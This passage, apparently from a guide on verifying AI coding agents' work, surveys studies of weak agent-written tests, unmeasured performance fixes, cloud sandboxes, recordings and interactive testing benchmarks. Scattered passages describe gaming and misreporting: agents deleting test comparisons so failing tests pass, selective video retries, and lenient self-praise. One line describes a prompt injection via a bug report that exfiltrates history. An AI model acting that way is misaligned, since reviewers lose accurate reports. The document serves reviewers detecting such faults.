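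Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, looked for such comparisons in tests written by coding agents. They searched the lines added in 86,156 sets of changes to test files, from 33,596 pull requests by five agents, for assertions. They counted an assertion as strong if it compared a value, checked for an error or type, or checked whether something contained an expected item. 80.2% of the sets had only weak assertions or none.

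That figure probably makes the tests look worse than they were. The search covered only the lines that agents added, so it found no assertion when an agent edited only the setup of a good test. Newly created files are a fairer sample, and the share of them with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also accounted for 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly describes one agent in the first half of 2025. Banik and colleagues also counted every plain true-or-false check as weak, although a check such as "the draft exists" can be exactly what a tester needs.

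The study also doesn't show that people write better tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects, some written with agents and some with no sign of one. Within the same project, tests added with an agent's help had 1.71 times the odds of containing an oracle. The two groups' tests ran similar shares of the code they accompanied. Developers worked with the agents on these changes and the projects had accepted them, which may explain part of the difference from Banik and colleagues' results.

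A more direct way to judge a test is to break the program and see whether the test fails. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had changed. The tests the agents had added detected 68% of them, compared with 46% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also detected 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. But they detected only 31% of the bugs in code that the task hadn't needed. So both the agent's tests and the benchmark's tend to miss bugs in unneeded edits.

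A test can make a precise comparison and still have the wrong expected value. If the correct rent is 640 but an agent's code returns 64, and the agent copies 64 into the test, the test will pass for as long as the bug remains. Banik and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which language models often wrote tests that recorded what a program did instead of what it should do. A reviewer reading the test can catch the error only if they know the correct rent from another source.

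Tests that people write for a benchmark can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 tasks, about a third of the benchmark, to be broken. Some tests rejected correct work because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked too little of the requested feature and accepted incomplete work.

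One easy check is to run the new tests on the old code. If they pass, they can't show that the change did anything. In FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues run the agent's tests on the original code and require them to fail. But the reviewer should also look at why they fail. Both of the charity's tests would fail on the old code because the old function took only one input and would reject the call. The empty test would therefore meet FrontierCode's criterion without checking that the draft was stored.

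### Speed has to be measured

Performance is one property that neither a diff nor an ordinary test can settle. Most tests compare outputs, and a slow program can produce the same outputs as a fast one. A reader may recognise a wasteful pattern in the diff, such as code that searches a whole list again for every item in it, but the time a fix saves depends on the list's usual length, how often the code runs and what else the machine is doing.

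Measuring a program's speed once may not be enough to tell whether a change made it faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which irrelevant details, such as the order in which a compiler joined a program's files, changed the program's speed enough to make an improvement look like a slowdown. A reliable comparison needs many runs of both versions under the same conditions.

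Qi and colleagues made such comparisons for 30 performance fixes that agents had written and projects had merged, each of which changed at least one test. They built the code from before and after each fix and ran the same operation on small, medium and large amounts of data. They ran each version 12 times at each size, alternating between old and new so that any drift in the machine's speed would affect both. A fix counted as successful if it cut typical resource use by at least 5% on the largest amount of data, the reduction was unlikely to be due to chance, and it met any specific figure the agent had claimed.

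Of the 30 fixes, 18 sped up the program as much as claimed, 3 sped it up by less, and 9 showed no clear gain, including 3 that made it slower. The tests that came with the fixes would rarely have shown whether a fix worked. For 28 of the fixes, the tests could run on the old code, and for 17 of those 28 they passed on it too. Only 2 of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code because it was too slow.

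A test's time limit can be too loose to be useful. In one pull request that Qi and colleagues examined, an agent added a test requiring a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The original code already did this in about 0.04 milliseconds, so the function could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

The amount of data can also determine whether a fix is an improvement. One agent replaced a linear search with a binary search. The new version was 9% slower with four entries, the number in the agent's test, but 4.8 times as fast with 600. To decide whether to accept the change, a reviewer needs to know how many entries users typically have, which neither the diff nor the test result would show.

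The same fix also introduced a bug. If someone added entries in descending order, the new search could fail to find one that was there. The fix was one of 14, out of 30, that changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In 10 of the 14, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was meant to handle. Qi and colleagues found these differences by generating extra tests for the changed lines and running them on both versions. The agents' own tests included none of the inputs that revealed the differences.

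Careful reading would have helped in some cases. An agent working on wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying sound, tried to make zooming faster by saving frequency data instead of recalculating it. The new code checks whether the saved data belongs to the current recording, but never records which recording it came from. For decoded audio, the check always fails and the program repeats the whole calculation. The mistake is visible in the 19-line diff, which the project's owner merged without comment four minutes after opening the pull request.

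Qi and colleagues chose the 30 fixes because they could build and measure them without a network, a database or a user interface, so the share that work may differ elsewhere. The agents' changes also date from October 2025 or earlier. In a separate trial, the researchers tested 23 fixes that projects had rejected even though the agents reported measurements, and only 6 of the claimed gains held up. That trial used fewer runs and a different standard, so the two results can't show whether maintainers are good at recognising fixes that work. Maintainers rarely seem to have checked, since anyone asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejections.

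Odd timing can also expose faults unrelated to efficiency. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed that remote logins on his test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. A contributor had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust and had hidden a backdoor in the tools that could have given an attacker control of affected machines. The project's source code was public, but nobody reading it had noticed anything wrong. Freund raised the alarm before most users would have installed the new version, which had reached mainly test releases of Linux.

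## Remote sandboxes and the recordings they produce

Freund noticed the delay because he was running the software. To run an agent's change, a reviewer usually has to download it, install its dependencies and set up some test data, which can take longer than reading the diff. Several companies now sell agents that do this setup themselves and run the changed program on a remote machine. The agent may then send the reviewer screenshots or a video of the program working.

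Cursor, which makes a code editor and coding agents, gave its cloud agents this ability in February 2026. Nelle and Robbins wrote in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* that agents working on their own in cloud sandboxes create more than 30% of the pull requests that Cursor merges. This is a vendor's figure about its own product, and it doesn't measure how well the merged work holds up afterwards.

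### Preparing the machine

The provider first creates a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on shared hardware) and copies the code repository onto it. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, every Claude Code cloud session (formerly Claude Code on the web) starts on a new machine with a fresh copy. This helps the reviewer, because a program that depends on a forgotten file on someone's laptop will fail on the new machine. But if a user starts a session from a branch that isn't on GitHub, the code-hosting site, Anthropic starts it from an earlier version or from the project's main code. A notice names the starting point, but a user who overlooks it may get a change built on the wrong version.

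The machine then needs the project's dependencies, the libraries and other programs its code relies on. Installing them can take minutes, so these products can save a copy of the disk after setup and start later tasks from it. That copy may be out of date. If a new installation fails, Cursor's agents keep starting from the last one that succeeded (Cursor, *Cloud Environment Setup*). In OpenAI's Codex, the script that updates a saved container is optional (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Cloud Environments*). An agent's tests can therefore pass with an older version of a library than the one the charity will install.

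Products also differ in what they do when setup fails. In the sandboxes that OpenAI hosts for developers, a failed setup command prevents the agent from starting. According to Cursor's *Development environments for cloud agents*, Cursor's agents continue on a basic machine, with a warning. The user still gets some code, but the agent may not have been able to run the program. In *Codex cloud*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user estimated that network errors made setup fail about 30% of the time. These failures left a package missing, so the project wouldn't build, though a retry usually worked. One person's estimate can't show how common the problem is, but a reviewer who relies on an agent's test results should check that setup succeeded.

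The program may also need secrets, such as a database password, and access to outside services. In Codex's cloud, secrets are available only during setup, and the agent then works offline unless the user allows internet access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. These restrictions protect users from attackers who plant instructions where an agent will read them. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a bug report containing a command that sends part of the project's history to a stranger's server. But an agent without secrets or a network can't test features that need them.

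Cursor allows internet access by default. Users can also give the agent a test account's password and the secret that generates the account's six-digit login codes, so the agent can test pages behind a login. These credentials give an attacker who tricks the agent more to steal.

According to Cursor's *Capabilities*, if an agent fails to log in to a connected service, such as a database, Cursor skips that service and continues the run. The failure appears in the run's event list, but a reviewer who reads only the pull request might assume that the agent had checked its work against the database.

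### Publishing the work and closing the machine

The agent edits the code, starts the application, tries it out and perhaps records the result. It then sends its changes to GitHub or a similar site, where the reviewer can read the diff and discuss it in a pull request. Pull requests from Claude's cloud sessions include a link to the session, so a reviewer with access can also read the steps the agent took.

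Even the diff can be incomplete at this stage. Before Claude first uploads anything to GitHub, Anthropic's diff view shows Claude's own edits but not changes made by commands it ran, such as a program that reformats files. After the first upload, the view omits anything that changed since the latest upload. A reviewer can avoid both gaps by asking Claude to upload everything first.

The provider also has to decide how long to keep the machine. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that originally kept the agent's log, harness and sandbox in one container, so the whole session was lost if the container failed. Anthropic moved the log and the harness out so that a new container can replace a broken one and the agent can carry on. As a result, a reviewer may still have a log of every command after the database those commands changed has disappeared.

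Anthropic also reclaims machines that sit idle. A user who reopens the session gets the old conversation on a new machine, and any command that was still running has stopped. Cursor keeps conversations indefinitely by default but deletes saved disks after 90 days without use, according to its *Secrets & Network*. A reviewer who may need to query the environment should therefore do so soon after the run ends.

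### What reviewers get from each product

The products differ most in whether the reviewer can do something the agent didn't do.

| Product | Where the agent works | What the reviewer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor cloud agents | Remote virtual machine with a desktop | Diff, screenshots, video, logs, a preview of the running application, and the remote desktop itself |
| Codex cloud | Remote container | Code changes and work log |
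| Claude Code cloud sessions | Remote virtual machine | Diff, transcript, and images the agent opened |
| Jules | Remote virtual machine | Plan and diff; the agent can also take screenshots of web pages |
| Antigravity | The user's own computer | Plan, diff, screenshots, browser recordings, and the application on the same computer |

Cursor offers the most direct access of the remote products. The reviewer can open the application in their own browser while it runs on the agent's machine, or take over the agent's mouse and keyboard. The charity's reviewer could leave a field empty, press "Save draft" and then look in the database. Cursor can also publish a project at a public web address, but it publishes the project's main code, which is too late for someone deciding whether to merge a change.

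Codex cloud can look at the web pages it builds, an ability OpenAI promoted in an event called *Use Codex cloud as your front-end design partner*. This helps the agent correct its own work, but doesn't by itself give the reviewer anything to interact with. OpenAI's *In-app browser* describes a browser in the Codex desktop app where users can open a page and comment on parts of it. This browser suits work already running on the user's own machine.

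Users of Claude's cloud sessions can't type commands on the remote machine and have to ask Claude to run them. A reviewer who wants to query a database therefore depends on the agent under review to run the query and report the result, though the transcript shows the command and its output. To check independently, the reviewer can transfer the session and its branch to their own computer and run the code there. Willison (2026) values a feature of Anthropic's desktop app that displays the images Claude opens during a cloud session, because it lets him see a page before the agent has uploaded any code.

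Google's Jules copies the project to a remote machine, carries out a plan and returns the changes for approval. An unofficial list of its tools, published by attogram, includes a browser check that ends with a screenshot. Google's Antigravity runs on the user's own computer. After coding, it may try the application in a browser and write a walkthrough with a screenshot or recording that the user can comment on, according to Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*. Developers can also run the Antigravity agent in remote sandboxes, according to Google's *Environments in managed agents*. These sandboxes expire after seven days of inactivity, according to Agno, whose software connects to them.

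When Google (2025) launched Antigravity, it advised developers to "Verify with Artifacts, not logs", because scrolling through an agent's tool calls is tedious. It claimed that screenshots and walkthroughs provide "the necessary and sufficient context" to validate the agent's work. These may be enough to check a colour change, but not to check that a button saves data. OpenAI advises users who give Codex internet access to always review its work log.

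### How much a recording can show

A recording is good evidence that something can happen. In one of Cursor's examples, a user asked an agent to explain a security flaw that could let a web page steal the clipboard's contents. The agent built such a page, copied a test identifier to the clipboard and recorded the page displaying it. If the recording is genuine, one successful attack shows that the attack is possible.

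Most requirements describe what should happen every time, and a single recording can't establish that. Another Cursor agent replaced a fixed label with one that should read "No linter errors" or "Found N errors", depending on how many problems an automatic check has found in a file. The agent tested it on a file with several errors and a file with none. Nelle and Robbins don't mention a test with exactly one error, for which a careless version would display "Found 1 errors". A reviewer could check this in the diff within seconds, but nothing in the video would prompt them to.

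A recording can cover a narrow range of data as well as a narrow path through the software. Cursor asked an agent to add links from each component of a plug-in to its source code, and named one plug-in to test with. The agent recorded itself clicking every component of that plug-in. According to the request, the source for one kind of component could be in either of two places. If the test plug-in uses only one of them, the recording can't show whether links to the other work.

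Since the agent usually chooses what to record, its misunderstandings carry over into the video. If the charity's agent never found the separate form for phones, the video won't show it. Long recordings can have the same problem. One Cursor agent spent 45 minutes testing the company's documentation site and returned a list of the features it had tried. The list is useful mainly because a reviewer can check it for missing features.

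A clip also leaves out what happened before it started. Suppose the charity's button works only one time in three, and the agent records up to five attempts, stopping when one succeeds. The chance of getting a good video is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. That video looks the same as one of a button that always works. The agent needn't intend to deceive anyone, because it may think it fixed something between attempts. The trace would show the earlier failures.

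The recorded program may differ from the one in the pull request. In the plug-in example, the page was behind a feature flag, a setting that hides unfinished features from users. The agent bypassed the flag to test the page, which was sensible, but it restored the flag before uploading the code, so the video shows a different version from the one uploaded. The agent also combined its work with newer changes by other people and resolved the conflicts. Nelle and Robbins don't mention a further test of the combined version.

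Changes after the recording can have the same effect. When automated checks fail, Cursor's agents try up to ten times to fix their own pull requests. A video recorded before the first fix then shows an older version. Reviewers can check whether the recording was made after the last change, or ask for a new one.

Sometimes the video is missing or won't play. In *Getting Video Demos out of Cloud Agents*, a thread on Cursor's forum, Mikil_Foss reported that agents usually attached broken video files made with a browser automation tool. When told to use Cursor's own recording tools, the agents often replied that they didn't have them. Cursor's staff called this "a known class of bug" and said a fix might take some time. The thread doesn't show how many users had the problem.

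Network rules can also block recordings. Cursor's agents upload screenshots and videos to a particular address, and a team that restricts internet access has to allow that address. If it doesn't, the uploads fail but the agent keeps working on its task. A pull request without a video may therefore come from an agent that tested nothing, or from one that tested thoroughly but couldn't upload the recording.

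Recordings can expose private information too. If a Cursor team embeds images and videos in pull requests on GitHub, anyone who has a file's long web address can open it without logging in. Warp's *Screenshots and videos in pull requests* describes a competing product that attaches private links by default and checks each viewer's access. The charity has good reason to use made-up applicants with either product.

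### Demonstrations that can be repeated

A reviewer can learn more from a demonstration by rerunning it. Willison's Showboat allows this because its documents include the commands as well as their output. For the charity, the commands might start the site with an empty database, save a draft with a rent of 640, restart the server and read the draft back. The reviewer can run them on the final version of the code and compare the results. They can also change the rent to a blank and run the commands again, which a video doesn't allow.

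Browser tests can work in the same way. In a session that Willison describes, Claude used his tool Rodney, which controls a browser through typed commands, to open a page, click a menu, wait half a second and take a screenshot. Claude found the menu "much cleaner". Another person could repeat the four steps exactly, but they would have to look at the screenshot to decide whether they agreed with Claude.

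Repeating a demonstration has drawbacks. The reviewer needs a suitable environment, which the recording was supposed to save them from setting up. They should also use a sandbox, because they are running code that an agent wrote. A script that sends an email will send it again. Some outputs, such as dates and random identifiers, differ between runs even when nothing is wrong. Until someone edits the script, it follows the path the agent chose, just as the video does.

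A reviewer can restore a snapshot and try other paths from it, but products use the word "snapshot" for copies made at different moments. Google's *Environment snapshots for faster tasks* (2025) describes a copy that Jules makes during setup and loads for the next task. Anthropic likewise saves the disk after the setup script finishes. A reviewer can use these copies to run the agent's code from a clean start, but needs a copy from the end of the run to see what the agent left behind.

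Most of these copies contain only the disk. Cursor's prepared environments keep files but lose running programs and anything held only in memory. If the charity's site kept drafts only in memory, they would be gone when the reviewer restored the copy and started the site. The loss would reveal a real fault, since applicants would lose their drafts whenever the server restarted. But restoring a disk can also hide a fault. If the agent had left a process running that slowed the machine, the restored copy would run normally.

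### When the sandbox differs from production

A reviewer with full control of the sandbox is still testing a substitute for production, the system that real users depend on. The sandbox's data is usually simpler. The charity's five made-up applicants may all have short names and complete addresses, while real applicants have apostrophes in their names, attach forty-page scans and return to forms they began under last year's layout.

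Outside services may be missing or fake. Under the default network setting, Claude's cloud sessions can reach a list of common developer sites but few others. If the rent form looks up addresses through a postcode service, the lookup will fail until someone adds the service to the list. The agent may then write a stand-in that always returns the same address. The agent's tests will pass, but they can't show how the form behaves when the real service is slow, rejects the charity's password or returns two matches.

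The machine is different too. Claude's cloud sessions have about 4 processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and 30 gigabytes of disk space, and the system may stop tasks that need much more memory. Docker makes software that packages programs into containers, and its cloud sandboxes can't use the hardware of the user's own computer. An agent in one couldn't test whether the charity's form prints properly on the office printer. A sandbox with one visitor also wouldn't show how the site behaves when 500 people apply on the same afternoon.

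These differences can also make correct work appear to fail. In some Claude sessions, programs that request the user's GitHub token receive a placeholder, and a proxy outside the machine inserts the real token when a request leaves for GitHub. A script that reads the token directly for another purpose will fail in the sandbox, though it might work on the team's own machines. A reviewer who doesn't know about the placeholder may reject the script.

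Suppose the charity's agent decides to store each draft as a file on the web server:

```
+def save_draft(form):
+    write_file(f"/srv/drafts/{form.id}.json", form)
+
+def load_draft(form_id):
+    return read_file(f"/srv/drafts/{form_id}.json")
```

The agent starts the site in its sandbox, fills in half a form, saves it and closes the browser. When it opens the form again, the draft is still there. The agent records this on video and writes a script that repeats the steps. The reviewer watches the video, runs the script, then takes over the desktop and finds the saved file on the disk with the correct rent in it. Everything works, so the reviewer merges the change.

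The real site runs on two servers, and a load balancer sends each visitor to one of them. A draft saved on one server doesn't exist on the other. If the load balancer assigns visitors at random each time, about half of the applicants who come back will find an empty form. The sandbox had only one server, so testing there could not have revealed this.

Here the diff is more useful than the running program, provided the reviewer knows about the second server and can therefore see from the file path that the two servers won't share drafts. A reviewer who doesn't know would need a test site with two servers, and one successful visit there would prove little. If each return visit has an even chance of reaching the right server, ten visits will almost always expose the fault, since all ten will succeed only about once in 1,000 times. But many load balancers keep sending the same browser to the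 same server. All ten visits would then succeed, and the fault would appear only when someone switched devices, for example from a library computer to a phone.

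## Testing software by using it

Interactive testing means operating the software as a user would and comparing what happens with what should happen. People have long done this by hand, and agents can now do it too. What a reviewer learns depends on what they try and whether they recognise a wrong result. For example, switching from the library computer to a phone exposes the fault in the charity's draft storage, but the reviewer has to think of doing it.

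### From the request to a bug report

The tester begins by working out what the program should do. With the charity's button, applicants should be able to retrieve a saved answer after closing the browser or switching to a different device. Saving a draft shouldn't submit the application, and one applicant should never see another's draft. The request doesn't state these last two requirements, but a caseworker would be alarmed if either weren't met.

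OpenAI's instructions for agents that test web pages, copied online as *playwright interactive*, tell the agent to base its list of checks on the user's request, the features it built and the claims it plans to make at the end. Each item in those sources needs at least one check. The agent must also add at least two scenarios that depart from the expected path.

Writing down the expected result before acting helps a tester judge the actual result. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had no expected result to check against. When a dialog wrongly stayed open after the agent created an item, the agent treated the open dialog as a deliberate feature for creating several items in a row.

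The tester then explores the program to find its screens and controls, and might discover the charity's separate form for phones this way. They carry out each check and compare the result with the expected one. A mismatch may not be a bug, since the tester may have clicked beside the button or looked before the page finished loading. Repeating the steps from a known starting point helps rule out such mistakes and shows which steps matter.

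A good report lets a developer repeat the test without having to trust the tester. OpenAI suggests asking Codex for the steps to reproduce each bug, the expected result, the actual result and the severity. The charity's report might read: "Enter 640 as the rent, save, and open the form on a phone. Expected: 640. Actual: blank. Severity: high."

Such reports are often enough for an agent to fix the problem. Wang and colleagues gave one agent's reports of 69 planted defects to a second agent acting as the developer, which repaired 67. One of the two it failed to repair was a "Reserve" button that did nothing. The developer couldn't tell from the report what the button was for, and made it scroll to the list of rooms, whereas in the original application it opened the checkout.

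### Scripted tests and open exploration

Once a tester knows which steps matter, they can write them down as an end-to-end test, a script that operates the whole application through its interface. This one uses Playwright, Microsoft's tool for controlling a browser from code:

```
page.goto("/rent-form")
page.fill("#rent", "640")
page.click("text=Save draft")
page.reload()
assert page.input_value("#rent") == "640"
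```

The script takes little time or computing power, so it can run after every change to the code, and it always checks the same thing. It would detect a later change that stopped the button from saving, but not that the new button covers the "Submit" button, because nobody wrote a check for that. A person or agent exploring the page might see the covered button at once, but might also miss a broken feature that a script would have detected.

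Exploration is therefore better for finding new faults, and scripts are better for making sure that old ones don't return. Willison combines them. When an agent finds a fault by trying out the software, he has it write a test that fails because of the fault, then fix the code until the test passes.

Many developers have avoided large browser test suites because a small change to a page can break dozens of tests. If the charity renames its button to "Save for later", the script above will fail even though drafts still work. Willison thinks agents make this much less of a burden because they can update the tests whenever the design changes. A reviewer should still read those updates, because an agent can make a failing test pass by removing the comparison that exposed a real bug.

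### Anthropic's planner, builder and evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of an attempt to build interactive testing into an agent's work. Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, wanted agents to produce complete applications from a prompt of one to four sentences. Earlier systems had produced applications that looked impressive but had bugs that showed up when someone tried to use them.

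The new system divided the work among three agents. A planner expanded the prompt into a specification but left out technical details, because a mistake in them would have carried into everything built afterwards. A builder then wrote the application one feature at a time. An evaluator used Playwright to click through the running application, and also tested the server's responses and the contents of the database.

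Before each stage, the builder proposed what it would make and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on the expected behaviours. The builder wrote code only after they agreed. The agreement for one level editor contained 27 criteria. After each stage, the evaluator graded the product's depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the builder had to try again with the evaluator's comments.

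Rajasekaran used a separate evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The separate model also tended to be generous, but making it sceptical was much easier than making the agent that built the software self-critical.

In the main comparison, the prompt asked for a program for making simple two-dimensional games, with a level editor, an editor for the game's images, behaviours for its characters and objects (the "entities"), and a mode for playing the result. Claude Opus 4.5 first built this alone, in 20 minutes and for $9. The opening screen looked about right. In play mode, the entities appeared but nothing responded to the controls, because the code that defined the entities wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game. A screenshot of play mode would have looked correct, with a character standing in a level.

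The three agents took six hours and cost $200. Their planner turned the same sentence into 16 features spread over ten stages. This time, Rajasekaran could move a character and play. But the character overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it, and one level had a wall too high to jump.

*Harness design for long-running application development* includes some of the evaluator's bug reports. One criterion was that dragging the mouse should fill a rectangle with the selected tile, but the tool placed tiles only where the drag began and ended. The code contained a function for filling rectangles, but releasing the mouse didn't trigger it correctly. A reviewer who searched the diff for that function would have found it and might have assumed the feature worked. In another case, the Delete key didn't remove a selected entity. The evaluator needed the running program to notice this fault and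 the source code to trace it to a line that required two values to be set, when clicking an entity set only one.

Claude was a poor evaluator at first. In early runs it would find a real problem, then decide it wasn't serious and approve the work. It also tested superficially and rarely tried unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. This took several rounds before the grades seemed reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in features deep in the application.

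The second large project was a music production program that runs in a browser. The project used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which could build for over two hours without dividing the work into stages, so the evaluator tested only at the end of each round. After the first round, it reported that the program looked impressive but that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. After the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing anything from the microphone. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music, because Claude can't hear.

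The whole run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70. The three rounds of testing took about 25 minutes and cost $10.39. The two further rounds of building, which acted on the test results, cost $42.77.

Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth paying for when a task is beyond what the model can reliably do alone. With Opus 4.5, the applications were close to that limit, and the evaluator found significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more parts of the work alone, and the evaluator was an unnecessary expense for those, but it still helped with the hardest parts.

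This is one engineer's account, and the game maker comparison used only one run of each system. The three-agent system also had a planner, a longer specification and 22 times the budget, so the better result can't be credited to the evaluator alone. Rajasekaran tuned the evaluator to match personal judgment, then used the same judgment to assess the products. The individual bug reports are stronger evidence than the comparison, because they describe faults that anyone with the program could check.

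### How many faults agents find

Rajasekaran couldn't know how many bugs the evaluator had missed. Researchers can measure this by giving agents applications with known faults. Wang and colleagues based their faults on 3,595 real bug fixes. They planted each fault in a working application, then replayed the same steps on the clean and faulty versions to confirm that the fault appeared. After people checked the results, 95 defects in 20 web applications remained. The agents could see the screen and use the mouse and keyboard for up to 300 actions, but had no list of things to test.

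The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 5.5, found 72.6% of the defects. The weakest of the seven found 6.3%, and 18 defects were missed by all seven.

Finding a defect takes three steps: reaching the faulty part of the interface, triggering the fault, and recognising that the result is wrong. Claude Code reached 94.7% of the defects, triggered 87.8% of those it reached, and recognised 87.3% of those it triggered. With a simpler harness, the same model found only 42.1% of the defects. Its rate was lower at every step, with the largest drop in recognition, to 61.5%. Raising the best agent's limit from 300 actions to 500 added only 3.2 percentage points.

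Faults that depend on a combination of actions were especially hard to find. In one application, the "Create" button stopped working whenever there was text in the search box. None of the six agents with the simpler harness found faults of this kind, nearly always because they never tried the button during a search. The "far" defects, which show up only on a later screen, were also hard to find. Claude Code found four of the eight.

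A single session that finds no defects is weak evidence that the software has none. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, found 24.7% of the defects in an average run and 45.3% across four runs combined, so even repeated testing missed more than half.

False alarms are harder to count because the applications had bugs besides the planted ones. Only 31.2% of Claude Code's reports matched a planted defect, but Wang and colleagues examined 20 of the unmatched reports and found that 11 described real faults. If that sample is typical, about seven in ten of Claude Code's reports were correct, though 20 reports are too few to be sure.

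The agents in these tests had to guess what each application was for. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the original request and asked them to write a checklist before testing. Every model covered less than 70% of the items on checklists that people had prepared for the same 100 applications. The models did well on features named in the request, but covered only about half or fewer of the unstated rules, such as not letting two people book the same meeting room at the same time.

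GPT-5.1 found 33.3% of the faults, the most of any model tested. With the human checklist instead of its own, it found 63.4%. Models have improved a good deal in the year since GPT-5.1 came out, so current ones would probably find more. The gap between the two scores still suggests that a caseworker who spends ten minutes listing what must never happen could help an agent more than a longer test session would.

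In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reading code with running it. They had Claude Code build 102 web applications, and people worked with AI models over many rounds to list the bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 then looked for the bugs in three ways: by reading the code alone, by using a simulated mouse and keyboard, and by writing short programs to control the browser. The benchmark's main score is based on the share of listed bugs found in each application.

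| Method | Score for bugs found (out of 100) | Score for reports that were correct (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | 35.87 | 10.60 |
| Mouse and keyboard | 32.94 | 27.83 |
| Programs that control the browser | 42.57 | 38.30 |

Claude's 42.57 with browser control was the best result of any of the 17 models tested, but its lead over only reading the code may come from applications with no listed bugs, where reporting nothing earns full marks. The published accuracy figures imply 23 such applications. Claude rejected all 23 when it only read the code, and passed 11 when it controlled the browser. If it reported no bugs in those 11, it found about 46% of the bugs in an average faulty application by reading the code, and about 41% by controlling the browser.

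Running the program therefore seems to have helped mainly by showing which suspected bugs were not real. The agent that only read code rejected 101 of the 102 applications, so its verdict is almost useless for deciding what to publish. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the code-reading agent, because browser-testing agents had helped compile the list of bugs, and real bugs missing from the list counted as false alarms.

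### When the tester is at fault

Testing agents also raise false alarms, often because they used the software incorrectly. The charity's script, for example, reloads the page immediately after clicking "Save draft", possibly before the browser has finished sending the draft to the server. The test may then fail even though the button works for anyone who waits a second. Kong and colleagues likewise saw agents mistake short delays in updating a page for broken features.

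*DiagEval* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how to tell real bugs from the testing agent's own mistakes. An existing agent, AppEvalPilot, had judged 502 web page tasks for which the correct verdicts were known. It marked 300 as failing, and 114 of those verdicts were wrong. On a second set of 429 cases, 132 of its 205 failing verdicts were wrong. A developer who trusted these results would have spent much of the time looking for bugs that didn't exist.

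One failed attempt shows only that one route through the software didn't work. DiagEval has a model read the record of the attempt and choose the most likely explanation. The agent may have clicked the wrong thing, missed something in a closed menu or further down the page, or misread the result, or the software may have been temporarily unstable. DiagEval then returns to a useful point in the attempt and tries another action, reveals more of the page, or repeats the step.

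In one case, an agent had to vote for a post in a particular forum. It failed, and a plain retry followed almost the same route and failed again. DiagEval tried a different route, on the hypothesis that the agent hadn't seen enough of the site, and the vote count rose from 1,500 to 1,501.

Two rounds of this cut the wrong failures on the first set from 114 to 46. Two plain retries corrected fewer than half as many. The cost per task roughly doubled, from 7 cents to about 15.

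DiagEval also approved more broken features. The published figures imply that these false acceptances rose from 37 to 63 on the first set. Overall accuracy still improved, from 69.9% to 78.3%, though the charity might consider the extra false acceptances worse than the errors avoided.

The increase is partly a result of DiagEval passing a feature as soon as one attempt succeeds. That rule makes sense for finding out whether a user can do something at all, but it would probably also pass a button that saves the draft one time in three. If a feature has to work every time, a single genuine failure is enough to reject it, even if a later attempt succeeds. A tester who sees both successes and failures should report how many attempts failed and under what conditions.

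### Whether agents look again after the last edit

A test, like a recording, applies only to the version of the program that the agent ran. An agent that edits its program after testing should run it again and check how it behaves.

Alibaba's *RecreationWorld* (2026) measured how often agents do this. Its benchmark gives an agent a running application and asks it to build a copy. The 250 tasks cover Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web, and hidden tests compare the copy's behaviour and appearance with the original's. The researchers searched the traces of four models to see whether the agent relaunched or reloaded the copy after the final change to its code and then looked at its interface.

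| Model | Relaunched and looked after the last edit | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.5% | 34.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% | 44.2% |

Every model ended more than half of its runs without checking the final version. The two models that checked least often also built the better copies, and the researchers caution against using this check as a measure of quality. An agent that skips it may have tested thoroughly before a harmless last edit, such as correcting a comment, and an agent that looks at the final version may still miss its faults.

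The agents also did little to find out how the original applications responded to different inputs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra typed two different values into the same field in only about 17% of their runs. An agent that enters only one value learns almost nothing about how the application handles others. This may be one reason the agents copied the fixed parts of an interface more reliably than its calculations and responses. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but its copies passed every test of behaviour in only 2.8% of tasks.

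## What browser automation cannot see or do

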